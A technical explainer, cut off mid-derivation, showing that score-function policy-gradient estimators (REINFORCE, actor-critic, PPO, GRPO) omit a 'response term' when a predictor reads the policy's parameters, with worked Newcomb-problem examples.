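# Score-function policy gradients and predictors that read the policy's parameters

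## Policies, predictors and Newcomb's problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. After each action, the environment returns a reward and perhaps a new situation, and over many rounds the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that express the agent's behaviour as a formula with adjustable numbers. They use the rewards so far to estimate which changes to these numbers would increase reward, and make those changes in small steps. REINFORCE, a simple and well-known policy-gradient method, and the actor-critic methods that extend it make this estimate by comparing how well the actions the agent happened to try turned out.

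The usual justification for score-function policy gradients assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. Some environments also respond to what the agent is disposed to do, because someone in them has predicted its behaviour after studying it or obtaining a copy of its code. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, is roughly the simplest case in which this difference changes which behaviour is best.

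### Policies and gradient ascent

A *policy*, written $\pi$, assigns a probability to every available action in every state that the agent may encounter. To act, the agent samples: if the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.7, a random number decides, and the agent goes left in about seven cases out of ten. The *policy parameters* $\theta$ are the numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, that fix these probabilities. An agent with one state and two actions needs only one parameter. If $p$ is the probability of the first action, a common choice is

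$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

which turns any real number into a probability: $\theta = 0$ gives 0.5, $\theta = 2$ gives about 0.88 and $\theta = -2$ about 0.12.

The *return* is the total reward from one run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Actions are random, and the environment may be too, so the same $\theta$ produces different returns on different runs. What the designer wants to maximise is their average, the *expected return*

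$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid \theta\,\right].$$

*Gradient ascent* is a way of climbing this function. The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast $J$ rises as that parameter grows, and the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

takes a small step of size $\eta$ uphill. With a single parameter this only means raising $\theta$ where the slope is positive and lowering it where the slope is negative.

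The agent does not know $J$, so it has to estimate the gradient from a record of sampled actions and the returns that followed. Score-function estimators, the kind that REINFORCE uses, do this with a formula that roughly speaking makes an action more probable when better returns followed it.

### Two boxes and a forecast

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A player faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The player knows all of this.

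Two standard principles of choice then disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The principle of dominance favours two-boxing, because the contents of the opaque box are already settled and taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more in either case. Expected utility favours one-boxing if one computes it from the probability of each forecast conditional on each choice. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100 about either choice, one-boxers average 990,000 dollars and two-boxers 11,000.

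For a learning agent, the problem must also specify what happens if the player randomises. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to flip a coin. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a smoother rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes. The predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it empty. The other box always holds 5. We use this version as the running example from here on.

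| | Opaque box full (probability $p$) | Opaque box empty (probability $1-p$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 | $10p$ |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 | $10p + 5$ |

At any fixed $p$, two-boxing pays exactly 5 more. The expected return of the whole policy weights the two averages by how often the agent takes each action:

$$J(p) = p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

Expected reward is highest at $p = 1$, where the agent always one-boxes and earns 10 per round. An agent that always two-boxes earns 5. Two-boxing is still the better action under every policy, including always one-boxing.

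The two comparisons are consistent because they vary different things. The rows of the table show two actions under the same policy, with the same chance of a full box, while comparing $J(0.5)$ with $J(0.6)$ changes the policy, and with it the chance of a full box. Raising $p$ by 0.1 gives up the sure 5 in one more round out of ten, which lowers the average reward by 0.5. It also fills the opaque box in one more round out of ten, which raises the average reward by 1.

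The predictor in this example is a *parameter-reading predictor*. It uses $p$ but has no information about which action the agent will draw, so for a given $p$, the random draw that fills the box is independent of the one that selects the action. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of the problem, the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary decision process can model those versions. They consider their own version more realistic for AI because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can work out the distribution it draws from. That argument is plausible for software whose code has leaked or is public, but it is weaker if the predictor also knows the random seed.

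The example also doesn't require the predictor to read $p$ perfectly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the other, where the predictor reads $p$ with accuracy $c$. It forecasts one-boxing with probability $(2c-1)p + (1-c)$, which equals $p$ when $c = 1$ and 0.5 for every $p$ when $c = 0.5$. Always one-boxing is optimal once $c$ exceeds 0.55. In the running example, moving $p$ from 0 to 1 gains $10(2c-1)$ and loses 5, so the threshold is 0.75. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so their result shows which policy is best but not what an agent would learn from experience.

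### Newcomb-like decision processes

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning environment is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s,a)$ that gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, a reward rule $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. Neither rule depends on the agent's policy, so two agents with different policies have the same probabilities of each next state and reward whenever they take the same action in the same state.

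In a *Newcomb-like decision process*, the transitions $T(s,a,\pi)$ and rewards $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ can depend on the policy $\pi$ as well as on states and actions. An MDP is the special case in which neither function depends on $\pi$. The running example is about as small as such a process can be, with one state, two actions and a reward that depends on $\pi$ only through $p$.

Every MDP has an optimal policy that never randomises, but Bell and colleagues show that this can fail when the rules depend on the policy. Their example is Death in Damascus, a puzzle by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man can spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who has already chosen a city, will kill him if they are in the same one. Suppose Death goes to Damascus with the same probability $d$ as the man's policy does, and survival is worth 10. The man's expected return is then $20d(1-d)$,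 which is 0 if he always chooses the same city and reaches its maximum of 5 when he tosses a fair coin.

The Bellman optimality equation fails as well. In an MDP, this equation says that the best policy takes the highest-valued action in each state, and many standard algorithms rely on it. In the running example, the best policy is $p = 1$, but under that policy two-boxing has a value of 15 and one-boxing has a value of 10. An agent that chose the higher-valued action would therefore abandon the best policy.

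### Cautious cars

Bell and colleagues motivate this with an example about self-driving cars. A company tests two driving styles by having its car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer trips, so the company deploys careful cars everywhere. Other drivers then learn, from the news or from meeting the cars, that the cars rarely take risks, and begin to cut them off and refuse them right of way. Trips become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

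Careful driving corresponds to two-boxing here. It is the better choice on any given day with the car's reputation fixed, which is what the experiment measured. Whether a careful policy is still better once the car's reputation reflects it depends on how strongly other drivers react. The experiment provides no information about that because the reputation never varied.

Human drivers do seem to react. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they dealt with an autonomous car. The experimenters attributed this to participants exploiting the car's defensive policy. The paper also cites Adam Millard-Ball's game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, taking the gap is a dominant strategy for everyone around it.

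Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found in a driving simulator that people respond significantly differently to cars that yield, cars that do not yield and cars that adapt to the human driver. These people may be reacting to the car's actions rather than its policy. A person who brakes because the other car has just failed to yield is responding to an action, which an MDP can handle by including the car's recent movements in the state. The Newcomb-like part is what people expect of the car before it has done anything. Bell and colleagues think that most real settings are only partly Newcomb-like, and that most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to its actions.

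Waymo changed its robotaxis' driving policy by hand. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that at a tied four-way stop the early cars "will always let you go". The company has since made them what it calls "confidently assertive", and a Waymo director told her that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. That reason would apply even if nobody had ever taken advantage of the cars. Still, the people who revised the driving style looked at its overall effects, which a learning algorithm that compares single manoeuvres does not do.

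One could also model the cars as a game in which the company commits to a policy and the other drivers respond. Game theory normally assumes that those drivers act in their own best interest. A Newcomb-like decision process allows any response, so it can represent drivers who misjudge small risks or have only a rough idea of what the car will do.

### What the two decision theories evaluate

An agent following *causal decision theory* judges an action by what it would cause, and treats everything the action cannot influence as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent two-boxes, because taking the second box has no effect on a forecast already made.

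*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. It is usually taken to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it might take is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In the running example, two-boxing is better than one-boxing by 5 at every $p$, so the only ratifiable policy is $p = 0$, which always two-boxes. This policy also has the lowest expected return.

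Evidential and causal decision theory are usually opposed on Newcomb's problem, but in the running example they can agree, and what they recommend depends on whether the agent is choosing an action or a policy. The predictor has access only to $p$. An agent that also knows $p$ learns nothing further about the box from the action it draws, so even an evidential comparison gives $10p$ for one-boxing and $10p + 5$ for two-boxing, which favours two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument, the "tickle defence", by which Ellery Eells tried to show that evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing. Evidential reasoning favours one-boxing when the agent evaluates $p$ itself, because $p = 1$ is evidence that the box is full. A causal theorist can agree about $p$, provided that the agent sets it before the predictor reads it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia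 of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while maintaining that one-boxing itself is irrational.

A policy-gradient learner involves both, because it adjusts $\theta$, and through it $p$, using the returns of single actions, each drawn at the value of $p$ at the time. At $p = 0.5$, its one-boxing rounds will average 5 and its two-boxing rounds 10, yet any increase in $p$ would raise its expected return. Bell and colleagues proved their convergence results for value-based learners, which estimate a value for each action, and left policy-gradient methods to future work. For someone about to train a policy-gradient learner, the practical question is whether $p$ will go up or down, and how to tell before the first run.

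## Deriving the estimator and finding its assumption about the environment

Whether a policy-gradient learner raises or lowers $p$ depends on the expected value of its gradient estimate. REINFORCE, actor-critic methods and the algorithms now used to train language models all get this estimate from the same short derivation, which rewrites the gradient of the expected return as an average over the agent's own experience. One step in the derivation is valid only if the environment does not depend directly on $\theta$.

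### The log-derivative identity

Consider a single random draw. Let $X$ take the value $x$ with probability $q_\theta(x)$, and let $r(x)$ be the payoff for that value. The expected payoff is $J(\theta) = \sum_x q_\theta(x)\,r(x)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_x r(x)\,\nabla q_\theta(x).$$

An agent can't estimate this sum by sampling, because the weights $\nabla q_\theta(x)$ aren't probabilities. Some are negative, and together they add up to zero. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log q = \nabla q / q$, so $\nabla q = q\,\nabla \log q$. Substituting this gives

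$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_x q_\theta(x)\, r(x)\,\nabla \log q_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(X)\,\nabla\log q_\theta(X)\,\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average, so the agent can estimate it by repeatedly drawing $X$ and multiplying the payoff by the *score* $\nabla \log q_\theta(X)$. The mean of these products converges to the gradient. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) gives the derivation in this form, assuming $q$ is smooth enough for the derivative to pass inside the sum.

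The logistic policy with one parameter makes a quick check possible. Its score is $1-p$ when the agent takes the first action and $-p$ when it takes the second. Suppose the first action always pays 3 and the second always pays 1. The average of payoff times score is then

$$p\cdot 3(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 1\cdot(-p) = 2p(1-p).$$

Differentiating $J = 1 + 2p$ directly gives the same result, since $J$ rises by 2 per unit of $p$ and $p$ rises by $p(1-p)$ per unit of $\theta$. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears in every calculation with this policy and is never negative, so it is often easier to leave it out and give slopes per unit of $p$.

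### The factors of a run

A reinforcement-learning agent makes a sequence of draws, and the environment makes draws in between. Call the whole record $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ a trajectory, let $G(\tau)$ be its return, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of start states. In a Markov decision process, the probability of a trajectory is a product of the start-state probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities:

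$$q_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log q_\theta(\tau) = \log\rho(s_0) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The next line takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$. Neither $\rho$ nor $P$ contains $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's part remains. The log-derivative identity then gives the score-function estimator:

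$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

REINFORCE runs the policy, adds up the scores of the actions it sampled, multiplies the sum by the return and moves $\theta$ a little in that direction.

The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the disappearance of the environment's factors "a surprisingly beautiful result". *Machine Learning and Quantum Devices* (2021) explains that the policy's parameters do not enter the transition probabilities, so one can take the gradient without knowing them. This is most of the method's appeal, because a detailed model of those probabilities would be very hard to build for most real environments. The agent needs the returns, which it observes, and its own action probabilities, which it can differentiate because they come from its own network.

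### The full gradient

Now drop the assumption. Let the start states, transitions and rewards all depend on $\theta$, as they may in a Newcomb-like decision process, and write $\rho_\theta$, $P_\theta$ and $G_\theta$. Both factors in $\sum_\tau q_\theta(\tau)\,G_\theta(\tau)$ now vary with $\theta$, so the product rule gives $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[G_\theta\,\nabla\log q_\theta] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla G_\theta]$. None of the logarithms drops out:

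$$\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]}_{\text{action term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[G\Big(\nabla\log\rho_\theta(s_0)+\sum_t\nabla\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla G_\theta\big]}_{\text{response term}}$$

The *action term* comes from changing the action probabilities while holding the environment's response to $\theta$ fixed. The *response term* comes from the environment's direct dependence on $\theta$, through the start state, the transitions or the rewards.

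The expected value of the score-function estimator is the action term, whether or not the environment depends on $\theta$. The agent collects its returns in the environment that its current $\theta$ induces, so they are valid for estimating $J(\theta)$ at that point, but they carry no information about how the environment would differ at a neighbouring $\theta$. Longer training runs and larger batches reduce the noise around the action term but do not change the gap between it and the true gradient.

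A gap of this kind does not always stop the policy from improving. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm, GPOMDP, accepts a biased estimate in return for less noise, and they note that a biased estimate should at least lie within 90 degrees of the true gradient. Small steps then still improve the policy, and with one parameter this only requires the right sign. However, the user can reduce GPOMDP's bias by moving a tuning parameter towards 1, while no setting of the learner reduces the error from a missing response term.

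A forecast made before the agent acts fits the formula as a hidden start state. In the running example, $s_0$ is the content of the opaque box. It is "full" with probability $\rho_\theta(\text{full}) = p$, the agent doesn't see it, and everything after that is an ordinary decision process. The response term is then $\mathbb{E}[G\,\nabla\log\rho_\theta(s_0)]$. Alternatively, averaging over the box first gives the two actions rewards of $10p$ and $10p+5$. These rewards depend on $\theta$, so the same quantity appears in $\mathbb{E}[\nabla G_\theta]$ instead. Both methods give 10 per unit of $p$. The split of the response term between "start state" and "reward" therefore depends on how the problem is written, which matters when estimating the pieces separately.

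The factorisation multiplies the probability of the box's content by the probability of the action, which is correct only if the two are independent given $\theta$. A parameter-reading predictor meets this condition by definition. If the forecast depended on the sampled action, the product would instead need the probability of the box's content given the action, which might not depend on $\theta$.

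The formula also needs $\rho_\theta$, $P_\theta$ and the rewards to change smoothly with $\theta$. Nozick's stipulation violates this condition. If the predictor fills the box only for an agent that is certain to one-box, then $J(p) = 5(1-p)$ for every $p$ below 1, and $J$ jumps to 10 at $p = 1$. The response term is zero everywhere below the jump, so even the full gradient points towards two-boxing. A logistic policy never reaches $p = 1$, and no method that follows local slopes would find the better policy. The smoother rule of Bell and colleagues avoids this problem, which is one reason it suits the study of gradient methods.

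### An older formula with the missing pieces

The pieces of the response term are older than REINFORCE. Baxter and Bartlett trace the score-function method, also called the likelihood-ratio method, to work from 1968 and 1969 by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva and by Reuven Rubinstein. They credit Peter Glynn, Pierre L'Ecuyer, Martin Reiman and Alan Weiss with extending it in the 1980s and 1990s to processes that keep returning to some fixed state. The extended formula sums $\nabla\log p_\theta(X_{t+1}\mid X_t)$ over a run, where $p_\theta$ is the probability of the whole transition, any part of which may depend on $\theta$. For a run of Newcomb's problem that starts before the prediction, the sum would also include the score of the prediction.

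The general method also covers payoffs that depend on the parameter. Baxter and Bartlett state that if the performance function contains $\theta$, one adds $\nabla r$ to the product of payoff and score. They cite two treatments of such rewards, by Marbach and Tsitsiklis in 1998 and by Baird and Moore in 1999. They don't say whether Glynn, Rubinstein or L'Ecuyer used the extra term, so their account shows only that the general formula included it before 2001 and that reinforcement learning researchers knew of it.

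Both kinds of environmental dependence disappear when the formula is specialised to an agent. In Baxter and Bartlett's account, the agent's policy selects a control, and the distribution over successor states is "a fixed function of the control", so the score of the policy can replace the score of the transition. Their companion paper, Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, also treats the environment as a fixed process and parameterises it by parameterising the policies. Simulation analysts had less reason to specialise the formula, because someone who writes a simulator for a network of queues knows where $\theta$ enters and can differentiate the simulator, whereas an agent in an unknown environment can differentiate only its own policy.

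Ronald Williams derived the estimator independently. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE for networks of randomised units. Each unit adjusts its weights by the product of a step size, the reward (minus an optional reference level) and the score, which Williams calls the characteristic eligibility. He proved that with a common step size, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward.

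Williams states the assumption clearly in his proof. He conditions on the unit's output and observes that once the output is specified, the weight has "no influence on the ultimate value" of the reward. The expected reward for a given input and output is therefore constant in the weight, so its derivative with respect to the weight is zero. A later step uses the fact that the input's distribution doesn't depend on the weight either, because the weight lies downstream of the input. In Newcomb's problem with a parameter-reading predictor, the weight does influence the reward after the output is fixed, because an agent with $p = 0.9$ that two-boxes finds a full box far more often than a two-boxing agent with $p = 0.1$.

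Williams also requires the inputs, and the rewards for each input-output pair, to come from stationary distributions, so that the expected reward for a given set of weights doesn't change over time. A predictor that always applies the same rule to $p$ can satisfy this for any fixed $p$. Expected reward is then a well-defined function of the weights, here $5 + 5p$, but the proof still fails at the step that assumes the weight has no influence on reward beyond its effect on the output. Stable results under a frozen policy therefore don't show that this assumption holds.

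### The policy gradient theorem

Most later algorithms rest on a different statement of the result. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, represent the policy by its own adjustable function, separate from any estimate of how valuable actions are. Their policy gradient theorem says that

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

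Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ in a run.

Sutton and colleagues point out that no derivative of $d^\pi$ appears in this formula, although changing the policy changes where the agent goes. The formula still accounts for this effect, because $Q^\pi$ for an action includes all the reward that the action leads to. For example, suppose an agent turns left with probability $p$ into room A, which holds a reward of 4, and otherwise turns right into room B, which holds a reward of 1. The expected return is $1 + 3p$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is 3. The score-function estimator multiplies the score of the turn by the reward found later in the room, and its average is also exactly 3. Newcomb's problem is therefore not a special case of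 policy gradients ignoring the policy's effect on which states the agent visits.

Now suppose that a guard has read $\theta$ and locks room A with probability $p$ before the agent sets out. Turning left then earns $4(1-p)$ on average, and the expected return is $4p(1-p) + (1-p)$. Its slope is $3 - 8p$, but the estimator averages $4(1-p) - 1 = 3 - 4p$ because it omits the $-4p$ due to the guard's reaction. At $p = 0.5$, the estimator averages $+1$ and the true slope is $-1$, so the average update moves $p$ in the wrong direction. The policy affects what the agent finds in both versions, but without this guard it does so only through the turn the agent takes. An environment that responds to $\theta$ only through sampled actions does not bias the estimator, however long or complicated the chain of consequences.

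The proof of the theorem shows the same division. The value of a state is $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$, so its gradient has one part for the change in action probabilities and one for the change in $Q^\pi$:

$$\nabla V^\pi(s) = \sum_a\Big[\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q^\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

To deal with $\nabla Q^\pi$, write $Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$, where $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward. If $R$ and $P$ are free of $\theta$, only the last factor has a gradient, and

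$$\nabla Q^\pi(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nabla V^\pi(s').$$

This expresses the gradient at one state in terms of the gradients at its successors. Applying it repeatedly sums the first part of $\nabla V^\pi$ over every state the agent might reach, weighted by the probability of getting there, and these weights add up to $d^\pi$. The finished formula fully accounts for how the visits depend on $\theta$.

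If $R$ and $P$ do contain $\theta$, every application leaves behind two extra pieces, and a start distribution that depends on $\theta$ adds another. The sum of these pieces is the response term in a new form:

$$\sum_{s_0}\nabla\rho_\theta(s_0)\,V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big[\nabla R_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\nabla P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The performative policy gradient theorem has this general shape.

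The assumption is easy to overlook because the theorem doesn't list it as a condition. Sutton and colleagues state the result "for any MDP", and the definition of an MDP gives every policy the same rewards and transitions. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists several conditions on differentiability and boundedness, all of which a smooth Newcomb-like process can satisfy. The assumption appears inside his proof, where he notes that for a given action, the rewards and transitions no longer depend on the policy.

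### Baselines

Raw score-function estimates are noisy. If every return is around 1,000, an action that happened to be sampled gets a large push even when it was slightly worse than the alternative, and only averaging over many runs cancels the excess. A *baseline* $b(s)$ reduces this noise: the learner subtracts from the return some reference level that doesn't depend on the action, and multiplies the difference by the score. The average is unaffected, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever $\theta$ is:

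$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Sutton and colleagues note that any function of the state will do, and suggest the best available approximation of $V^\pi$.

With a parameter-reading predictor, a baseline still reduces noise without changing the estimator's average, which is the action term. It can introduce an error if a designer adds the response term. Suppose the designer knows $\rho_\theta$ and estimates the start-state part of the response term by multiplying $\nabla\log\rho_\theta(s_0)$ by the return minus the code's existing baseline. If that baseline is the exact value $V^\pi(s_0)$, then $G - V^\pi(s_0)$ averages zero for every start state, so the estimate of the start-state part also averages zero. A constant baseline would avoid this problem. For the transition part, the baseline may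 depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$ but not on the next state $s_{t+1}$.

Williams requires the baseline to be independent of the unit's output, given the unit's weights and input. During training, engineers sometimes give the baseline information that the acting policy doesn't have. If that information includes the content of the box, and the predictor's forecast depends on the sampled action, then the baseline is correlated with the action and the proof above no longer applies.

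The identity behind baselines, that the score averages to zero, also explains why some rewards that contain $\theta$ need no correction. Language-model training often subtracts a penalty proportional to $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. This makes the reward depend on $\theta$, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla G_\theta]$ belongs in the gradient, but the penalty's gradient is a multiple of the score, which averages to zero. The same holds for the entropy bonus that Williams and Jing Peng added to the reward in 1991 to keep a policy from settling too early, if one computes it from the log-probability of the sampled action.

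### Reward-to-go

A second noise reduction starts from the observation that an action can't change rewards that came before it. Instead of multiplying each score by the whole return, the learner multiplies it by the rewards from that step onwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^k r_k\Big].$$

This is the *reward-to-go*. Williams suggested the idea for "causal" rewards, which depend only on earlier inputs and outputs. Baxter and Bartlett argue that later transition probabilities do not influence earlier rewards, and remark that the full proof is "not entirely trivial".

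Some predictors pay before the agent acts. For example, a customer may pay a deposit of 10, and the agent then decides whether to deliver, which costs it 5. The agent doesn't learn whether the customer paid until after it decides. If the customer reads the probability of delivery $p$ and pays with that probability, the expected return is $10p - 5p = 5p$, so always delivering is best. Reward-to-go drops the deposit, so the learner compares $-5$ for delivering with 0 for not delivering. Plain REINFORCE keeps the deposit in the return, but for a given $p$ the deposit is independent of the sampled action, so it only adds noise. The two estimators have the same average, and both omit the response term.

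Plain REINFORCE and reward-to-go differ if the customer somehow forecasts the sampled action. Suppose the forecast is right with probability $\alpha$ whichever action the agent draws. Agents that deliver then receive the deposit with probability $\alpha$ and the others with probability $1-\alpha$, so the average return from delivering is higher by $10(2\alpha-1) - 5$. Plain REINFORCE measures this difference, which is positive when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.75. Reward-to-go still gives $-5$. It therefore assumes, as plain REINFORCE does not, that earlier rewards carry no information about later draws beyond what the state already contains. Most implementations drop past rewards by default, so the version the training library uses matters when a test environment includes an advance payment.

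### Critics, PPO and GRPO

An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates values from experience. In the advantage version, the learner multiplies each score by an estimate of $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, the *advantage* of action $a$ over the policy's average in state $s$. Sutton and colleagues consider a learned value function essential for rapid learning. They prove that a critic of a suitable form, fitted to $Q^\pi$, can replace $Q^\pi$ in the policy gradient theorem without changing the gradient.

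That result is the action term. A critic learns the value of each action under the current policy, and in the running example even a perfect critic gives two-boxing a positive advantage whenever the policy has any chance of one-boxing. A better critic makes the learner follow the action term more reliably. The convergence proof is limited in the same way. Sutton and colleagues show that their procedure drives the gradient to zero in any MDP with bounded rewards, but in a Newcomb-like process the update uses the action term, which can reach zero far from any maximum of $J$. Aryal and colleagues summarise a parallel finding by Bell and colleagues that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies.

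*Proximal Policy Optimization*, or PPO, is an actor-critic method that takes several small steps on each batch of data. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes it as one of the most widely used algorithms for controlling robots and virtual characters, and developers also use it to train language models. PPO weights each estimated advantage by the ratio

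$$w_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that gathered the batch, and it removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1. At the start of an update the two policies coincide, and the gradient of $w_t$ is exactly the score. The first step of PPO therefore follows the usual advantage estimate of the action term. The cap on the ratio limits how far the policy moves on one batch, without supplying anything about how the environment would respond.

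Later steps on the same batch use the assumption again. To reweight old runs exactly as if a new policy had produced them, we multiply by the ratio of each trajectory's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The start-state and transition factors cancel from that ratio only if they don't depend on $\theta$. They don't cancel when a predictor reads the policy's parameters, because it filled the boxes in the batch according to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and would have filled them differently for the new policy.

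For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token, so the transition can't depend on $\theta$. The environment can depend directly on $\theta$ only through the prompt, if someone chose or wrote it after studying the model, through the grader that assigns the reward, or through the replies of a user, tool or other program in a longer exchange.

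*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is a variant of PPO without a learned critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward as a baseline, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If the predictor sets the content of the box once per prompt, that content shifts every reward in the group equally, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. In any group that contains both choices, the two-boxing responses earn exactly 5 more than the one-boxing responses, so the group pushes the policy towards two-boxing. Plain REINFORCE also pushes towards two-boxing on average, but its updates vary far more, because a one-boxing run with a full box still earns more than a two-boxing run with an empty one.

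## Calculating what the learner does when the predictor reads its parameters

In the running example, both parts of the gradient are short enough to calculate by hand, and they have opposite signs. Under the logistic policy, one-boxing earns $10p$ on average with a score of $1-p$, and two-boxing earns $10p+5$ with a score of $-p$, so the score-function estimator averages

$$p\cdot 10p\,(1-p) + (1-p)(10p+5)(-p) = -5p(1-p).$$

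The $10p$ cancels because the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent draws. This leaves the guaranteed 5, which the agent collects only by two-boxing.

The response term, 10 per unit of $p$, becomes $+10p(1-p)$ per unit of $\theta$, and the full gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = -5p(1-p) + 10p(1-p) = +5p(1-p).$$

This agrees with differentiating $J = 5+5p$ directly. At every $p$, the estimator has exactly the right size and the wrong sign.

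Suppose the opaque box holds a prize $M$ and the other box a sure amount $K$. The action term is then $-K$, the response term is $+M$ and the true gradient is $M-K$, each multiplied by $p(1-p)$. The estimator averages only the action term, so it has the wrong sign whenever $M$ exceeds $K$. It was equal and opposite to the true gradient in the example above only because $M = 2K$ there. With Nozick's amounts, and leaving out the factor $p(1-p)$, the estimator averages $-1{,}000$ and the true gradient is $+999{,}000$. The learner's speed towards two-boxing depends on $K$ and not on $M$, but the money it loses by getting there depends mostly on $M$. If $M$ is smaller than $K$, two-boxing is the better policy, and the estimator only exaggerates the slope.

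### The learning curve

Each update changes $\theta$ by $-5\eta\,p(1-p)$ on average, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change in $p$ picks up another factor of $p(1-p)$. If the steps are small, and $t$ stands for the learning rate times the number of steps, $p$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -5p^2(1-p)^2.$$

For a learner that starts at $p = 0.5$, integrating gives

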